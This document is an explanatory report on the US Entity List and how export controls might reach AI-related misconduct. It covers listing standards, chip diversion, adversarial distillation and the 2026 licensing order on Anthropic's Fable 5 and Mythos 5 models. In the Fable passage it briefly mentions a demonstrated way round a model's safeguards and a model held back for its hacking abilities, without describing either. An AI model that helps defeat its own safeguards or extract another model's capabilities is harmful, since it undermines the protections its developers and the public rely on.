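# Using the US Entity List against foreign companies for AI-related misconduct

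## What is the Entity List, and what counts as AI-related misconduct?

The Entity List is the US government's list of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals to whom nobody may send certain US-controlled goods, software or technology without a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list and publishes it as a supplement to its export regulations. A listing cuts a party off from some or all American supply. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications maker, is the best-known party on the list. Others range from chip factories and universities to small trading firms that buy electronics for Iranian weapons.

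In 2026 an American AI company accused Chinese developers of copying its system, and the Entity List came up as a possible penalty. Whether the list suits that purpose depends on what it can cover under ordinary export control rules.

### Export controls in plain terms

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending something abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which the president signed in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. BIS exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the government had previously kept in force under a 1977 emergency-powers law.

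Most items the EAR control are "dual-use". The *Export Control Reform* chapter of the U.S. Code, where the Act is codified, defines a dual-use item as one with both civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement applications. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" includes information in any form needed to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing manufacturing instructions can therefore require a license, just as shipping machine parts can. An item is "subject to the EAR" if the regulations claim jurisdiction over it, wherever in the world it is.

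Congress also defined three ways in which an item can move:

- An *export* is the sending of an item out of the United States in any manner. It includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, so a foreign engineer who reads controlled source code in a California office has received an export.
- A *reexport* is the sending of an item from one foreign country to another, or the release of its technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States.
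- An *in-country transfer* is a change in the end use or the end user of an item within one foreign country, as when a Malaysian data center resells its servers to a Malaysian neighbor.

Companies often make mistakes with reexports. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and its Korean arm agreed to pay about $252 million to settle BIS's allegations of unlicensed reexports, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS had put one of the company's customers on the Entity List. Applied Materials moved the assembly and testing of partly American-made machines to South Korea, and its compliance staff reasoned that this made the machines Korean. BIS disagreed and set the largest penalty the statute allows, twice the value of the transactions.

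A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, BIS handles applications and the Defense, Energy and State Departments help review them. Most ordinary goods need no license for most destinations. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) distinguishes controls on a technology or a country from an "actor-based approach". The Entity List is an example of the latter. Its license requirement attaches to the recipient, so a part that can go to one factory without a license may need one to go to a listed factory nearby.

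BIS reviews license applications for most listed parties under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Exporters "can always apply for a license", BIS (2025) said in a September statement. Those who export without applying risk civil and criminal penalties. BIS reported about $324 million in such penalties for calendar year 2025 in its *Annual Report to Congress*.

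The Act's statement of policy allows export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary for two purposes. The first is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The second is to significantly further US foreign policy or to meet US international obligations.

### How the list began and grew

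BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997. Its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) says the aim was to inform the public of parties whose activities raised the risk that exported items would end up in programs for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds later expanded to activities that the State Department had sanctioned, and then to activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests in general. The title of an August 2008 rule included this last ground.

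Since the grounds for listing were widened, a party need not have broken the EAR to be listed, and BIS confirms that not everyone on the list has done so. Under the general ground, a party's conduct need not even involve an item subject to the EAR, which is why people can propose using the list against conduct such as copying a chatbot. Congress gave the practice a firm statutory footing in the 2018 Act. BIS now cites section 1754 of the Act as its authority to keep a list of foreign persons whom the government has determined to be a threat to national security and foreign policy, for instance in its rule *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

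The available counts come from outside the agency and do not all measure the same thing, but they clearly show that the list has grown. *Entity List*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki copied from Wikipedia, gives about 200 companies for the list's first decade, when the government seldom used it. The Wire China's *What Is the U.S. Entity List* (2020) gives close to 1,300 companies for May 2020. The data firm Kharon counted more than 3,400 entities in September 2025.

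Much of the list's growth came after its purpose changed. From 2018, the first Trump administration used listings to keep advanced chip technology from particular Chinese firms, including Huawei. The Biden administration added more, including companies in advanced computing and AI in 2023. Both administrations also used the list against networks that bought parts for Russia and Iran. Between 2018 and 2024, BIS made additions every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher (2026), *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*.

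The Chinese share is harder to determine. The Wire China wrote in 2020 that most listed companies were Russian or Chinese, but did not give separate figures. Of the 82 entities that BIS added in March 2025, 53 were in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 82 More Entities*, and Kharon counted 23 Chinese companies among the 32 added that September. Chinese entities made up two-thirds of the two batches combined, but this is only a rough guide to the whole list, which holds many Russian entries from earlier years.

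BIS added 29 entities in October 2025 but none in the first half of 2026, after a trade truce between Washington and Beijing. Koren and Spicher call this the longest gap in additions since 2008. The truce also led BIS to suspend the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which had extended each listing to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule would cover 20,000 companies in China alone, several times the number of names on the list. As of November 9, 2026, the suspension was set to last until January 10, 2027.

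### The other lists

News reports often conflate the Entity List with other US lists, and legislators sometimes do too. For example, an amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June puts the Entity List and several others under a single definition of restricted parties. The lists have quite different effects. BIS maintains four of those in the table.

| List | Who runs it | What it forbids |
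|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS (Commerce) | Sending a listed party the items named in its entry, often everything subject to the EAR, without a license |
| Military End-User List | BIS (Commerce) | Sending certain items to named military end users without a license |
| Unverified List | BIS (Commerce) | Nothing outright. It marks parties on whom BIS could not complete a check of how they use US items, and an exporter must resolve that warning before shipping |
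| Denied Persons List | BIS (Commerce) | Any dealing that breaches the order by which BIS took away a person's export privileges |
| Chinese military companies list ("section 1260H") | Defense Department | Defense Department contracts with listed companies and entities they control, since June 30, 2026. It blocks neither exports nor assets |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control | Nearly all dealings by US persons with a listed party, whose US property the Treasury freezes |

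The Treasury's blocking list is the harshest of these because it covers money and services as well as goods. The Denied Persons List is the closest to a punishment, because BIS uses it to withdraw a named person's export privileges. BIS adds a party to the Entity List because of what it might do with future shipments.

Readers most easily mistake the Defense Department's list for the Entity List, since both name large Chinese technology firms. For years the market treated it as naming and shaming, as the newsletter Geopolitechs puts it in *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*, and the contracting ban is its first tangible legal consequence. The list grew from 134 names in 2025, according to *An Updated 1260H List* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, to 188 by June 2026. The June notice gives a short reason for each name, most often a tie to the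 Chinese state or to its policy of drawing civilian industry into defense work, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Listed companies also face a higher risk of being added to a separate Treasury list that restricts American investment, Morrison Foerster warns in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026).

### Four kinds of conduct

"AI-related misconduct" is a label for four kinds of conduct that have led to Entity List listings or to calls for them. It is not a legal category in the 2018 Act or the EAR. BIS lists a party for acting, or being likely to act, against US national security or foreign policy interests, and any involvement of AI is one of the facts it considers.

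**Building AI for a foreign military.** In December 2022 BIS added 36 entities in China and Japan, many of them major developers, makers or sellers of AI chips with close ties to the Chinese government. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said the rule would limit China's ability to use AI and advanced computing for "military modernization and human rights abuses", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*. BIS also justified part of its March 2025 additions as a way to keep high-performance computing from military use.

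**Supplying AI for repression or spying.** This category covers the second half of Estevez's phrase. Examples would include selling face recognition to a police force that persecutes a minority, or helping an intelligence service sift intercepted messages. BIS has listed makers of surveillance equipment. This conduct is often hard to separate from military work. BIS accused some of the chip companies it listed in September 2025 of supplying China's "military, government, and security apparatus."

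**Diverting AI chips.** Chip diversion means moving controlled AI chips to a buyer or country the government did not license them for. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, with six others in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Its stated reason was a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion of advanced computing commodities", as quoted by the news site Bot Mutiny in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not allege that any diversion had happened. Days earlier, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it had named Entity List designation among the measures it would consider against foreign persons who help evade its new chip rules. That document uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for what older rules call "AI", because an executive order changed the term.

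**Copying or stealing AI models.** This is the newest of the four categories. An *AI model* is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Model weights* are the numbers the model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. BIS tried to control weights through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered models with unpublished weights that were trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

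Developers let outsiders use a model in one of two ways. With *API (application programming interface) access*, a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers and gets answers back, while the weights stay on those computers. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them.

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The alleged misconduct is *adversarial distillation*, which is distillation at scale through access that the model's owner has forbidden. Unlike someone who steals a model's weights, someone who distills it gets only its outputs and must still train another model to imitate them.

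DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose low-cost model startled the industry in January 2025, has been accused of nearly every kind of AI-related misconduct. According to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026), a senior State Department official said in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. In 2026 Anthropic, an American competitor that develops the Claude models, said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had run a campaign to extract Claude's capabilities illicitly. Reuters also reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the listing as of June 2026. The committee acted before Anthropic made its accusation, so its approval was not based on that accusation.

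## What does a listing forbid, and what does it leave untouched?

An Entity List entry governs what other people send to the listed party. How much it blocks depends on the entry's wording and on which goods, software and technology the EAR cover. If the Commerce Department had published the DeepSeek listing that the interagency committee approved in 2025, the new legal duty would have fallen on DeepSeek's suppliers, and Americans could still have used its chatbot and paid for it.

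### The license requirement

Section 744.11 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, requires a sender to get a license for the items named in the entry whenever the listed party is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. An intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, who handles the goods in transit. A seller therefore still needs a license to ship to an unlisted warehouse if the listed company placed the order.

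Each entry is a row in Supplement No. 4 to Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and one column gives the license requirement. It often covers "all items subject to the EAR", which includes goods classified as EAR99, meaning they are subject to the regulations but not on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of specifically controlled items kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An American company can ship an office chair, which is EAR99, to most buyers in China without a license, but BIS requires one if the buyer's entry has that wording. Other entries require a license only for goods on the Commerce Control List.

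Since 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been able to list an address without naming a company, for example when several listed parties share one office. Exporters then need a license to ship to anyone who uses that address. BIS can also impose the same requirement for an unlisted company by sending an exporter a private letter, for instance because it suspects the company is a front for a listed one. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters.

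Another column in the entry gives the policy BIS will use to review license applications. For most listed parties it is a presumption of denial, and for some it is case-by-case review. A shipment can need a license for more than one reason. An advanced AI chip needs one for China because of what it is, and a listed buyer adds another requirement. The exporter files a single application, which BIS reviews under both policies and denies if either calls for denial.

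A listing also removes license exceptions, which are standing permissions in the EAR that let exporters skip the application for certain low-risk shipments. Exporters can use one for a listed party only if the party's entry or the regulations preserve it, and the few that remain are narrow. One covers parts that keep civil aircraft safe, for listed parties in India and Pakistan. Another, for government and international programs, applies to dealings with JSC Integral, a listed company involved with the International Space Station.

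Listings usually take effect on the day they are published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The additions in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on March 28, 2025. Such notices normally include a savings clause that lets goods already aboard a carrier under an actual order finish the trip if they arrive within about a month. BIS's chip rule of November 2026 similarly gave shipments already under way 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The clause does not cover goods still in the seller's warehouse, even if the buyer has paid for them.

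The penalties fall on the sender. For willful violations, the 2018 Act allows fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil maximum is the greater of $300,000 per violation, which BIS adjusts for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Civil liability is strict, so BIS need not prove that the sender meant to break the rules. Applied Materials paid its settlement although its compliance staff had believed the shipments were lawful. A listed company breaks no rule by being on the list, but it can be liable if it helps arrange an illegal shipment or becomes a sender itself by reexporting American goods.

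### How foreign-made goods come under the rules

The license requirement covers only items subject to the EAR, so its reach depends heavily on whether a product made in Germany or Taiwan counts as one. Such a product can count because of its American contents or how its maker produced it.

The content test, called the *de minimis* rule, compares the value of controlled American parts with the price of the finished product. The long-standing thresholds in section 734.4 of the EAR are 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Only parts that would themselves need a license for the destination country count toward the total.

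Suppose a German company sells a laboratory instrument for $100,000 to a listed institute in China. The instrument contains $50,000 of American parts. Of these, $30,000 worth would need a license if shipped to China on their own, and the other $20,000 worth are cables, housings and screens that would not. The controlled share is 30 percent of the instrument's price. Because this exceeds 25 percent, the instrument is subject to the EAR and the German company needs a license from Washington to sell it. If the company replaces $10,000 of the controlled parts with Japanese ones, the share drops to 20 percent and, unless some other rule applies, the listing no longer restricts the sale. A listing therefore gives foreign suppliers a reason to use fewer controlled American parts.

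Under BIS's November 2026 chip rule, sellers cannot rely on the content threshold for foreign equipment that contains advanced AI chips if they have reason to know the equipment will end up in a restricted data center (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

A chip with no American parts can also be subject to the EAR. If a Taiwanese factory makes the chip using American software, or on machines built from American technology, a foreign direct product rule may apply. Several of these rules apply only to particular listed parties, which BIS marks with numbered footnotes.

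*Footnote 1* applies to Huawei and its affiliates. When one of them is involved in a deal, the footnote extends the license requirement to foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology and software. The rule is fairly lenient by the standards of the list, since all the usual license exceptions remain available for these goods. BIS also reviews applications case by case if the goods can support only telecommunications equipment below the 5G level.

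*Footnote 4* is the mark on an entry that matters most for an AI company. It applies a wider product rule for advanced computing and allows no license exceptions. BIS already controls the most advanced AI chips for every company with headquarters in China, so for a Chinese developer the mark mainly adds limits on less advanced foreign-made parts that the general chip controls would allow. BIS can list a company without the mark, as it did with Megaspeed.

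*Footnote 5* covers machinery for making chips, so it matters far more to a chip factory than to an AI developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The license requirement varies with the machine, the country it leaves from and the location of the seller's parent company, and BIS drops it for certain sellers whose governments impose equivalent controls. Unless the entry provides otherwise, BIS reviews a license application case by case when a foreign machine outside these controls could do the same job.

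Under all three footnotes, the license requirement applies to covered goods regardless of destination or recipient. A supplier who ships a covered part to an unlisted assembler in Vietnam may therefore still need a license if a company marked with one of the footnotes ordered the finished product.

### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

Large companies rarely buy everything under one name. Until September 2025, BIS applied a "legally distinct" test. A listing covered the company's branches in the same country, because a branch is legally the same company, but it covered a legally separate subsidiary only if BIS listed that subsidiary too. BIS repeatedly had to issue new rules to add newly created affiliates.

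The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced that test with an ownership threshold. If listed parties together own 50 percent or more of a foreign company, directly or through other companies, the restrictions apply to that company automatically. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for blocking sanctions.

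If one listed firm holds 30 percent of a joint venture and another holds 25 percent, the rule covers the venture because together they hold 55 percent, even though neither controls it alone. If the stakes are 30 and 15 percent, the total is 45 percent and the rule does not apply. A total of exactly 50 percent is enough, as in BIS's own example, where the stakes are 35 and 15 percent.

When the owners' entries differ, the strictest terms apply to the venture. In BIS's example, the company with the 35 percent stake needs a license for everything subject to the EAR, under a presumption of denial, while the other has a narrower requirement and case-by-case review. The first company's terms apply to the venture, and would even if the two stakes were swapped. Footnotes also pass to the venture, so one owner with a Footnote 4 designation can make it subject to the advanced computing rule. If the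 covered venture owns half of another company, that company is covered as well.

Selling to the 45 percent venture still carries some risk. BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake, or overlapping board members, as a warning sign that goods might be passed on to the listed owner. The End-User Review Committee can also list the venture by name. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but does not know how much, must determine the share or get a license before shipping, unless an exception applies. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) therefore advises companies to map the ownership of their foreign customers.

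BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to produce only about 170 more license applications a year, although the rule affects an estimated 20,000 companies in China. This may be because most sellers would drop such customers, since few exporters will spend money on an application that BIS has said it will presumably refuse.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it on November 10, 2025, and the suspension now runs through January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the "legally distinct" test applies again, and the 55 percent venture can buy what any unlisted company in its country can buy, as long as the goods do not go on to its owners. A seller who knows that the listed parent is the real end user still needs a license.

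### What a listing leaves open

The Entity List does not forbid buying from a listed party. An American can order a listed company's phone, subscribe to its software and pay the bill, because the EAR regulate the movement of items and a payment is not an item. But Treasury's blocking sanctions would stop the payment.

The rules can still apply to ordinary purchases when the customer sends something to the listed company. A customer who returns a faulty device to a listed manufacturer for repair is exporting the device. An American engineer who pastes unpublished design files into a chatbot that a listed developer runs on its own servers would be exporting technology, just as if the engineer had emailed the files. Running the developer's published model on a home computer would not export the files.

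General Prohibition 10 of the EAR also forbids people to deal in an item when they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that Huawei's Ascend AI chips were probably made in violation of US export controls, and that anyone who uses them, anywhere, risks breaking this prohibition, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). The risk comes from how Huawei obtained the chips, as its listing would not by itself stop anyone from buying them.

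Published material is outside the EAR. Under section 734.7, this includes software and technology that are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, so a listed developer may download an American open-weight model, study it and build on it. The exemption covers only what the American developer has published, so its engineers need a license to privately send the listed company unpublished training code.

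### Is remote access an export?

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that giving a customer remote use of cloud software or computing power is not an export, so long as the provider transfers no software or technology. In one statement, quoted by WilmerHale, BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and the industry has relied on them heavily.

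On that reading, a listed AI developer that cannot buy an American chip may rent time on one. BIS has tried to narrow the gap by putting pressure on the people who supply and run the hardware. In May 2025 it warned that a foreign company that trains AI models for Chinese firms could itself end up on the Entity List if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register eased BIS's policy on certain chip sales to China but required buyers to screen their customers and prevent remote access by prohibited parties. The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, whether or not they are on the list.

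These measures mostly apply to chips, which BIS clearly can regulate, and to what the chips' owners do with them. But WilmerHale reads the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority because the rule also restricts a service. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency power over remote access, and this suggests it was not sure it already had that power.

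The same question is harder to answer for access to an AI model through an API, though before June 2026 the cloud opinions seemed to settle it.

Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. On June 9, 2026 it released a public version, Fable 5. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

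Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, whose product was at stake, wrote that the government seemed to be worried about a way to get round Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

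Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One was the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used that section, according to an export control expert whom Reuters consulted. The other was an EAR provision that lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use that provision for a license requirement covering every foreign person in every country.

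Commerce then lifted the controls in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that on June 30 he announced BIS had withdrawn the June 12 controls on both models. Fable became available again on July 1. Lutnick did not give up the claimed power. He wrote to Anthropic that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

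None of this appeared in the Federal Register. BIS had used private letters for AI hardware before. In April 2025, for example, it used one to require a license for sending Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

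Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person is itself an export, so the legal dispute is over what counts as a "release". Commerce has to show that answering a foreigner's prompt releases the model.

The best argument for treating model access as an export may be distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on an American model's answers, then access gives it some of what makes the American model valuable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out this argument and finds it weak under the existing rules. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that does not reveal the underlying technology. The essay also compares model access with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. A skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct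 source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The comparison with object code helps with a foreign engineer in California but not with a customer in Shanghai, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For the customer in Shanghai, the question is whether any part of the model leaves the country. The cloud opinions are better support for Anthropic's side here, because only the model's answers are sent abroad and the weights stay in the United States.

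Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a way around the problem. A model's individual answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or make a controlled item. If an answer explained how to build a restricted machine, for example, the provider would clearly have released controlled technology. But Lutnick named only the models in his letter, not particular outputs, and he did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help to make. Rozenshtein's theory would justify controls on some answers, but it offers much less support for a ban on all use by foreigners.

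The essay argues that Anthropic could also invoke the exemption for published software because Fable was so widely available. I doubt that defense would be strong, and it fits poorly with the first one.

 

Anthropic never published the model itself, and if users receive too little of it for a release, they hardly receive enough for a publication.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Lutnick announced the withdrawal a week later. The regulations' text and BIS's past advice favor the customer's side, but the June letters show that the government is willing to act on the opposite view.

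The Entity List's usefulness against distillation depends on whether access to a model is an export of an item subject to the EAR. If it is, an entry that covers all such items already forbids American developers from serving the listed company without a license, and BIS needs no new rule. If it is not, the EAR allow a listed laboratory to keep using American models, and only the providers' terms of service restrict it.

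**The end of the control on model weights.** Sending someone a model's weights is a much clearer case of an export than letting them ask the model questions, because a file changes hands. The AI Diffusion Rule added the weights it covered to the Commerce Control List under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. BIS required a license for them worldwide, with a presumption of denial outside a short list of allied countries. A matching product rule extended the control to weights that a foreign company trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips.

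BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations, as the National Law Review pointed out in July 2026, and BIS could have revived it without notice. ECCN 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not rely on it, and a control on weights might not have covered API access anyway. BIS removed both the entry and its product rule effective November 19, 2026.

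The removal of ECCN 4E091 makes the Entity List more important for model weights, because no remaining control written specifically for weights stops an American company from sending an unpublished model to a Chinese customer. If the weights are technology or software subject to the EAR, which most lawyers would probably accept, sending them to a customer whose listing covers all items subject to the EAR would still require a license.

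### An imaginary listed developer

The table applies these rules, as of December 2026, to a hypothetical AI developer headquartered in China. Its entry covers all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no footnote.

| What the developer wants to do | Effect of the listing | Other rules and open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Buy servers | Suppliers need a license for American servers, and BIS will presumably refuse it. Foreign-made servers need one if they exceed the US-content threshold or fall under a product rule | Servers with the most advanced AI chips need a license for any company with headquarters in China. A Footnote 4 designation would bring in more foreign-made parts |
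| Rent cloud computing | None, on BIS's older advice, if the provider transfers no software or technology | The November 2026 rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. BIS could list a foreign provider |
| Use an American model through an API | Unsettled. None on the older advice, but a license requirement on the reading behind the June 2026 letters | The provider can refuse service under its own terms |
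| Download an American open-weight model | None, because published weights are outside the EAR | Unpublished code or private technical help from the American developer would need a license |
| Sell its own model to Americans | None. Americans may use it and pay for it | A customer who sends the developer unpublished software or technology subject to the EAR needs a license |

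## Who decides on a listing, and by what standard?

At least three government departments would normally have to vote to put the imaginary developer on the list. They would not need a conviction or proof that the company had broken an American rule, and they would not have to ask the company for its side of the story.

### The legal standard

Section 744.11(b) of the EAR sets the general standard for listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security may add a party if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau may also add anyone acting on the party's behalf.

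The wording about facts means officials must be able to point to something particular, so a hunch should not be enough, and neither should the mere fact that a company is Chinese. But the facts only have to give reasonable cause for the belief, not prove it, and the belief can concern something the company has not done yet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed this standard in 2007 and adopted it in a 2008 final rule, *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities*. One public commenter asked what standards the "specific and articulable facts" would have to meet. BIS did not set any. It replied in the final rule that nobody could describe in advance every action that might be contrary to US interests, and that trying to would be counterproductive.

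The standard is even looser about the conduct, which need not involve exports or break a US law. One commenter asked BIS to avoid listing companies that comply with the laws of their own countries, particularly allied ones. BIS refused because the purpose of listing was to protect American interests, and it declined to apply international standards of business conduct for the same reason. It left relations with allies to the State Department's representative on the committee that votes on listings.

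BIS may not list a US person under section 744.11, so an American company that smuggled AI chips would face prosecution or a denial order instead.

### The five examples

The regulation gives five examples of conduct that could meet the standard:

- *Supporting people engaged in acts of terror.* A commenter asked what "acts of terror" meant. BIS thought that common usage was clear enough, but it pointed to definitions in the federal criminal code as examples.
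- *Strengthening a state sponsor of terrorism.* This covers actions that could improve such a government's military capability or its ability to support terrorism. A private company can qualify. The State Department decides which governments count, and BIS noted in 2008 that it had never designated China, so this example does not fit a company that builds AI for the Chinese army.
- *Dealing in conventional weapons against US interests.* Making, moving, servicing or repairing weapons can be enough, and so can supplying the parts, technology or money for it.
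- *Preventing an end-use check.* In such a check, US officials verify who is using an American item and for what. A company can block one by refusing entry, giving false information or stalling. BIS later added cases in which the host government persistently fails to cooperate, so a company can end up on the list because of something its government did.
- *Risking a violation of the EAR.* The committee must believe that reviewing shipments to the party in advance would help BIS prevent violations. Commenters wanted to limit this example to imminent and serious violations. BIS refused, partly because imminence was already the test for a temporary denial order, a different measure.

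The last example is the closest to chip diversion, and the reason BIS gave for listing Megaspeed in November 2026 resembles it.

None of the five examples mentions AI, software or copying. BIS could still list a company for such conduct, because it deliberately made the examples broad and illustrative. Before 2008, BIS sometimes found no ground in the regulations for listing a party it was concerned about, and issued special orders instead. A listing for copying an AI model would probably have to rest on the general language about national security and foreign policy.

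The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added human rights to the listing standard gradually. One example in the 2007 proposal mentioned harm to the human rights of people living under state sponsors of terrorism, but BIS dropped the phrase in 2008 to make the example clearer. In 2012 it began to state in its notices that human rights abuses could be grounds for listing, and it first listed companies for them in October 2019, over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) added "the protection of human rights throughout the world" to section 744.11, which BIS presented as confirming a longstanding position. The same rule listed five Chinese electronics companies over their part in a campaign that included high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs.

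Breaking the law can still matter, but BIS treats it as a separate problem. In 2008 it said that a violation would probably call for other action, either instead of a listing or in addition to one. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, for example, and Bot Mutiny found no report of charges when BIS listed the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba said its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, was included in the same group of listings by mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

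### From proposal to publication

The End-User Review Committee makes every decision to add, change or remove an entry. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the Commerce Department chairs the committee, the State, Defense and Energy Departments are members, and the Treasury joins "where appropriate".

A case begins when one of these agencies sends a proposal to the chair. An AI company that believes a foreign rival has copied its model can take its evidence to Commerce or State, but it cannot itself bring the case to the committee.

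The chair circulates the proposal, and the agencies have 30 days to vote unless they all agree to postpone. Adding a party takes a majority. If the Treasury is not involved, four agencies vote, so three must be in favor. Changing or removing an entry takes a unanimous vote.

The unanimity rule also applies to changes that would make an entry stricter. For example, every agency on the committee would have to agree to add the usual footnote for foreign-made goods to Megaspeed's entry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the footnote is missing, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS rejected his concern, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

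According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (last checked in August 2026), an agency that loses a vote can escalate the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board, and then to the president. A case also moves up a level if the members reach the deadline without a majority.

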